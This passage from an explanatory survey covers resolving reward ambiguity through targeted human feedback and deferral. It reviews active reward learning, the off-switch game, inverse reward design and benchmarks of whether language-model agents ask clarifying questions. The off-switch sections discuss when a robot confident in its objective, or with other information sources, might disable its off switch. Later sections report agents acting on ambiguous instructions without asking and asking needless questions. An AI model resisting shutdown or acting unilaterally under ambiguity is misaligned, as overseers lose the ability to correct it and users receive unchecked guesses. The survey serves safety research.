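The developer can also ask people to compare A and C directly. If r and r′ start out equally likely, one person choosing C over A makes r′ about 7.4 times as likely as r, because that choice has a probability of 88% under r′ and 12% under r. Three such choices in a row raise the odds to about 400 to 1 in favor of r′.

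*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) applies this principle to classifiers. It trains one network with two output layers, both of which must fit the labelled data. Training also pushes the two layers' predictions towards statistical independence on unlabelled examples like those the system will later be used on. Making the predictions opposite would not help, since a classifier and its exact reverse rely on the same features. People then label the examples on which the two layers differ most, and the developer keeps the more accurate layer.

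In one test, every waterbird in the training photographs stood in front of water and every land bird in front of land, so a classifier could label them all correctly from the background alone. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across the combinations of bird and background.

| Method, with two models or output layers | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the better model after new labels | 36.0% |
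| Output layers trained to disagree, keeping the better one after new labels | 82.4% |

The extra labels barely helped the ordinary ensemble because both of its members relied on the same misleading feature, so there was no good model to select. A model with output layers trained to disagree did better with 4 labels than two methods that fine-tune a single model did with 128. The method needs unlabelled examples in which bird and background vary separately. It also did less well on a dataset of faces where the misleading feature was only partly reliable, reaching 55% on the worst group, while a rival method tuned with labels for every group reached 81%.

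Reward modelling has its own version of the idea. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, save labels by asking only about prompts on which an ensemble disagrees. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 responses and every reward model votes for its favourite. The disagreement is the entropy of the votes,

−Σ p × log p,

where p is the share of votes for a response. It is zero when all the models pick the same response and grows as the votes spread out. A threshold recalculated for each batch sends the contested prompts to a labeller, and the ensemble labels the rest itself. Those labels train the policy but never the ensemble, which would otherwise be learning from its own guesses.

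The method is also meant to separate the two kinds of disagreement. It drops pairs for which the reward models' average uncertainty is high, with individual predictions close to an even split, because labeling such a pair would add little information. The pair C and A would be kept, since r and r′ make fairly confident but opposite predictions.

The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of a fixed baseline, after correcting for length, and how many labels the training used. Online DPO uses a label for every prompt. SEA is an earlier method that also uses an ensemble but doesn't select prompts by disagreement.

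| Starting model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9%, 64,000 labels | 14.2%, 45,300 labels | 15.3%, 31,500 labels |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.8%, 64,000 labels | 11.5%, 45,300 labels | 11.7%, 27,300 labels |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5%, 38,400 labels | 44.4%, 27,300 labels | 44.4%, 18,300 labels |

AERO matched or slightly beat SEA with about a third fewer labels. In a control on the smaller Llama model, the researchers sent the labeller the same share of prompts but chose them at random, and the results were worse at every budget they could compare. So choosing prompts by disagreement mattered, as well as asking fewer questions. The labeller was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question, which makes each label more informative than a real person's would be.

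In the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a larger reduction in the labels needed. With Gemma models, their method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. The method also updates the models continually as labels arrive and changes the reinforcement signal, so the choice of questions accounts for only part of the gain. Their figure of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

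Choosing questions by how much models disagree doesn't always work better than choosing them at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested both on 12 simulated control tasks. Its disagreement-based method matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks, but did so badly on two that its average across all 12 looked worse than that of random questioning. People may also find the most informative question hard to answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot ask about the aspects of a task that a person's earlier teaching had covered poorly, and explain what each question was about. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other.

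Targeted feedback is the only one of these methods that removes multiplicity by adding evidence. It can also show that every candidate is wrong. If people split evenly between A and C, neither r nor r′ would still fit, and the developer would have to fit a new model that scores C at 1. But targeted feedback can miss errors on questions that people are never asked. When AERO's reward models agree on a prompt, AERO labels it without asking people, so any error the models share goes into the policy's training.

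### Training models so that separate runs agree

Eaton and colleagues start from an identity about two models and their midpoint, the model that always predicts the average of the two. Write E₁ and E₂ for the models' mean squared errors, E for the midpoint's, and D for the average squared difference between their predictions. Then

D = 2 × (E₁ + E₂ − 2E).

For example, suppose the true value is 1 and two models predict 0 and 4. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, and the midpoint of their predictions, 2, has a squared error of 1. The squared difference between the predictions is 16, which equals 2 × (1 + 9 − 2 × 1). Two models can therefore disagree a lot only if averaging their predictions would give a squared error far below the mean of their two errors.

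The rest of the argument limits that improvement. In stacking, a developer trains k models independently and fits a linear combination of their predictions. The midpoint of two such combinations uses at most 2k models, so it can't beat the best combination of all 2k. If R(k) is the expected error with k models, then

expected D ≤ 4 × (R(k) − R(2k)).

If doubling the number of models would cut the error from 0.30 to 0.29, the expected squared difference between two runs is at most four times that reduction, or 0.04, which means a typical difference of at most 0.2. Eaton and colleagues construct cases that come arbitrarily close to this limit, so the factor of 4 can't be reduced in general. The same reasoning applies to neural networks, because two networks of size n can be joined into one of size 2n that outputs their average. This requires training to find nearly the best network of each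 size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The practical advice is to keep doubling until the error on held-out data stops falling.

Combined models can agree closely without being accurate. Eaton and colleagues describe a collection in which almost every model is useless and one rare model is perfect. Two developers who each combine a few models from it will almost certainly miss the perfect one, so their results will agree closely but be equally bad.

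The bound could reassure a developer about A and B but not about C. Where it applies, it removes variation due to chance. A developer who then takes the agreement as a sign that the feedback settled everything will miss what the feedback left open.

Training models to agree also makes it harder to target questions, because it removes the disagreement used to choose them. Lee and colleagues had to push their two output layers apart before the disagreement was useful. It can be reasonable to do both at different stages, using diverse models to find the questions worth asking and training for agreement once people have answered them.

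## Deferring to a human when the models disagree

A system that defers acts when all or nearly all the models that fit the feedback favour the same action, and otherwise asks a person. It handles disagreements as they come up, whereas targeted feedback is gathered before deployment and can settle how a reward model scores a whole class of responses. With deferral, the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which model is right, but does need someone who is available, pays attention and knows more than the models do.

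### What a question is worth

Suppose a system must give a single response and considers r and r′ equally likely. A is worth 1 under both. C is worth −1 under r and 3 under r′, so its expected value is also 1. If the system asks a person who knows what they want, they will pick A if r is true and C if r′ is, for an expected value of 2. If asking reduces that value by c, the result is 2 − c, which is better than acting at once when c is below 1. If only A and B were available, both models would favour A, so asking would not improve the choice, however much they disagreed about C.

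But the person may pick the wrong one of A and C, which loses 2 units whichever reward is true. If this happens with probability p, asking has an expected value of 2 − 2p − c and is worthwhile when c is below 1 − 2p. If the person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they are wrong 12% of the time here, which lowers the limit on c to 0.76. The majority of three such people would be wrong 4% of the time, so the two extra opinions together raise that limit by only 0.16.

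The system's own confidence matters as well. Let q be the probability of the less likely reward model. If the system always follows the person's answer, the gain from asking is

2 × (q − p) − c.

Asking a person helps only if they are wrong less often than the system would be acting on its best guess. When the system is 90% sure of one model, asking a person who errs 12% of the time makes things slightly worse, even if asking takes no time or effort.

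Many systems ask a person to approve a proposal instead of choosing between responses, and a busy person may approve without checking. If the person checks a share v of proposals, chooses correctly on those, and approves the rest unchecked, asking is worth 1 + v − c on average, whether the system proposes A or C. Proposing A, the response people have already judged, is safer because an unchecked A earns at least 1, while an unchecked C can earn −1.

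If a person has no settled preference between A and C, their answer is effectively a coin toss. Then p is 0.5 and asking is worth 1 − c, which is less than acting at once. The calculation is also less reliable in this case, because it assumes that either r or r′ was true before anyone asked. The person may still want to make the choice themselves, but that reason for asking is about control and would remain even with a better estimate of the reward.

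### When a system gains by accepting correction

In the methods described so far, the developer decides when the system asks a human. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, studies a robot that decides this for itself. The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and having the robot off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise value for the person but is uncertain about U.

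If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Compared with the better of the other two options, it gains

min(average benefit if U is positive × probability that U is positive, average harm if U is negative × probability that U is negative).

This formula applies to the three-response example if the proposed action is to replace A with C and switching off means keeping A. U is then −2 or 2 with equal probability, so the gain from asking is min(2 × 0.5, 2 × 0.5) = 1. As before, asking is worthwhile only if it reduces utility by less than 1.

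The gain from deferring depends on the system being uncertain about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of U, the utility of its action to the person, has reason to wait only if the person never errs. A system optimised for a single reward model r′ is in the same position, because its objective doesn't allow for the possibility that r is the correct reward. Keeping several models that fit the feedback is one way to give the system that uncertainty.

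For a person who errs more often when little is at stake, they assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

σ² × s − |μ| × P(override),

where s is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and P(override) is the chance that the person reverses the robot's best guess. Take a person who approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time, and let μ be 1. With a standard deviation of 1, waiting loses about 0.12. With a standard deviation of 2, it gains about 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

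Later analyses also made deference depend on both the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too sure of what the person wants has less incentive to let an irrational person switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone when the person is not fully rational. This doesn't show that uncertainty is enough, so a developer can't rely on adding uncertainty alone to get safe behaviour.

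Exaggerating a robot's uncertainty can also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggeration did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. They concede that the person is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

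### Treating a written reward as evidence

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out where it could come from when a designer writes the reward by hand. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and assumes that the designer tested it only in the training environment. Under this assumption,

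P(written reward, given the true one) ∝ exp(b × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training),

where b reflects how good the designer is at the job. True rewards that lead to the same behaviour in training remain about equally plausible, whatever number the designer happened to write.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested this on a grid where a robot heads for a target and prefers dirt to grass. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that took the written reward literally might drive through it. A second, more cautious robot inferred that the weight on lava could be anything, planned for the worst of the plausible rewards, and went around. In another test, some cells looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. Both robots did worse when the written reward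 relied on a classifier that sorted the terrain into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot had to find a weighted sum of the raw observations that explained behaviour planned on the classified terrain, and at the same time work out how uncertain that reward was.

Neither robot asked a human any questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the worst would also make a robot avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one before. They expect that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions. These questions can help only if the robot's list of possible rewards includes a reasonable approximation of the true one.

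### How many questions it takes to avoid irreversible mistakes

A learner usually finds out about an untried action by trying it, which is a bad plan if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. With no other information, no algorithm can do better than guessing, so the system needs someone to ask.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps the most probable models of its environment and follows the plan whose worst case across those models is best. It hands the decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, that the chance of it asking the mentor falls towards zero, and that a sufficiently cautious agent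 will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. The method requires far too much computation to run exactly.

In Cohen and Hutter's scheme, the mentor chooses the action instead of just approving one the agent proposes. They note that a mentor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions unprompted. Asking the mentor what they would do can therefore be safer than asking them to approve a proposed action.

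Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, come closest to a formal version of acting where the models agree. Their system imitates a person and keeps a set of plausible models of that person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks with whatever probability is left over. Suppose the two plausible models are the policies optimised for r and r′ with β = 0.5:

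| | A | B | C | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy optimised for r | 88% | 12% | 0.07% | |
| Policy optimised for r′ | 30% | 4% | 66% | |
| Cautious imitator | 30% | 4% | 0.07% | 66% |

In a toy simulation, the system imitated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions, or about 4% of the times a client wanted a restaurant. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

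Their theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities. This guarantees that questions eventually become rare, but for this simulation the limit is roughly 10⁵⁰ if all the models start equally likely, which is too large to give a useful estimate of when. All the guarantees also require one of the models to describe the person exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.

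*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, a system that asks its mentor about only a vanishing share of its decisions can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and picks the right action in each independently, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. A system that asks too few questions has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but over a long enough run the risks add up to near certainty.

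The outlook improves if the mentor follows a policy simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Then the system can drive both the total chance of catastrophe (beyond the mentor's own) and the rate of questions towards zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result to systems that must also earn a high reward. Over T decisions, the number of questions grows roughly as

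T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2)),

where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a million decisions take about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues call this "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that starting with existing data could reduce it considerably.

Their algorithm defers to a person when a situation is unfamiliar, rather than when models disagree. If all the reward models overrate C together, a disagreement test would miss the error, but an unfamiliarity test would still send C to a person because nobody has judged anything like it. However, the algorithm needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem.

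It also occasionally asks at random in familiar situations, to keep learning. Random checks can catch errors that every model shares, though slowly. If all the models are wrong about one decision in 1,000 and people check 1% of decisions at random, they will find such an error about once in 100,000 decisions.

### Withholding decisions when retrained models disagree

Deferral is more practical to test with classifiers, because a developer can retrain them many times and count the cases where the copies disagree. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) had several copies of a model vote on each case. The ensemble answers only if a statistical test at the 5% level rejects an even split between the two most common answers. Otherwise it gives no answer, and a person can decide.

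The test requires nine votes out of ten, or 15 out of 20. An ensemble of five models withholds every answer, because even a unanimous vote would happen by chance 6% of the time. The models in the table differed only in their random starting weights.

| Data | Cases on which single models disagreed | Withheld by 10 models | Withheld by 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
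| Income | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Epileptic seizures | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |

The second column counts a case if any two of 24 models gave different answers. No two selective ensembles gave opposite answers to the same case. But one ensemble could answer a case that another abstained on, so whether a model or a person decided a loan application could still depend on chance.

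The accuracy figures for the German data imply that an ordinary majority vote would have been right on only about half the cases that the ensemble of 20 withheld. Those are good cases to hand to a human, since almost any competent person should do as well. But the Warfarin ensemble withheld only 3.1% of cases and was wrong on about 31% of the rest. Its members agreed on those wrong answers, for the same reasons that reward models in an ensemble share errors, so the vote did not flag those cases.

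*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* uses a similar rule for models trained on different samples of the data. It sets a minimum for self-consistency, which is how reliably the retrained models give a case the same answer, and withholds the prediction for any case that falls below it. One version first averages the models in groups and applies the minimum to the averages. The withheld cases generally have a higher error rate than the others. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) uses the same research to argue that predictions for some individuals vary so much between models that they are effectively arbitrary.

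Withheld cases never count as disagreements, so withholding raises consistency by construction. A system that withheld everything would be perfectly consistent and useless, like the ensemble of five. Any consistency figure therefore has to appear with the share of cases withheld. People also have to decide those cases. If a service handled a million requests a day and withheld 3%, they would have 30,000 decisions to make each day, or 500 hours of work at a minute each. With that workload, they would be likely to approve cases without checking them.

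### Learning when to hand over

Disagreement shows where the models are unreliable but not whether a person would do better. Methods that learn to defer try to estimate both. In principle, a system should hand over a case if

(its chance of error − the person's chance of error) × the cost of an error

is greater than the cost of asking. Suppose loan officers were right on 60% of the German cases that the ensemble of 20 withheld. Handing over that sixth of all cases would then raise overall accuracy by less than two percentage points compared with a majority vote. If they were right on 45%, it would lower accuracy, although the models are no better than a coin toss there.

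Cohen and colleagues describe several experiments in which a system learns to act from a demonstrator and to recognise when it needs help. Zhang and Cho's 2017 method predicts the system's own error and asks for help when the prediction passes a threshold. A 2019 method also hands control to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagrees, which made the imitator more robust. A 2021 method takes people's attention into account. Once the demonstrator has taken over, the system resumes only when its predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold. It asks more questions in total but interrupts less often. All of these experiments used environments that restart after a failure, so the systems could make mistakes that Plaut and colleagues rule out.

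Developers can also train language-model agents to judge when a question is worth asking. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to do this, then gave it a mixture of vague and clear instructions. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Other methods with similar asking rates made the right decision much less often. Developers have to count needless questions too, because an agent that asks about every instruction never misses a vague one.

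### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

*When and What to Ask* (2026) proposes a measure for each kind of mistake. The first is the share of final answers that an agent gave only after settling every missing point. The second is the share of conversations in which the agent asked at least one more question after everything was settled.

Models often fail to ask the user for information they need. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with essential information removed, and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average almost halfway through the work, by which time they could already have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

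Newer models still usually don't ask for clarification. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) had agents operate a computer for simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

The models also often asked about the wrong things. Of the 609 questions they asked in total, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in only 78% of runs when the user had asked to review first, and in 16% when the user had told them to go ahead.

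Whether an agent more often asks needless questions or clarifies too little depends on the model. In *LHAW* (2026), a language-model judge found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 trials that included any question, and too little clarification in 31% of the Gemini trials that did. Across all models, the share with too little clarification was 26% overall and 48% in runs that failed.

An agent can succeed at a task without asking a question it should have asked, and its success rate may not show this. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents used a first-person view of the user's surroundings to work out which item to select on a website. The researchers reviewed every successful run on 28 tasks that called for clarification. Terra, one of the models, succeeded 23 times, but in 20 of those runs it chose while at least two items still fitted the request. Gemini did the same in 18 of its 21 successful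 runs. In those runs, the agents acted like a system that produces C without asking when r′ happens to be true.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes failures with the opposite outcome in a simulated science laboratory. The researchers removed the rule for which box matched each experimental result. Some agents put the object in a different box from the one they had chosen with full instructions, and never asked for the missing rule.

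Agents seem able to phrase a question. *iPrefBench* (2026) gave all the phone-operating agents it tested near-perfect marks for how they worded their questions, although they sometimes left out options visible on the screen, such as the colours in stock, so the user had to look them up. The paper concluded that the difficulty is in recognising when a question is needed. A single policy has no second model to disagree with it, so it has to notice the gap in its instructions by itself.

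Getting an answer doesn't always help either. In *PersonaCUABench*, a language model played the user, and 78% of its answers added details that were not in the task. Another 9% conflicted with the task, and runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Among runs of the same task, those in which the agent asked a question did better than those without one for four models and worse for five. Real users might answer more reliably because they know what they want, or less reliably because they hadn't thought about it before the agent asked.
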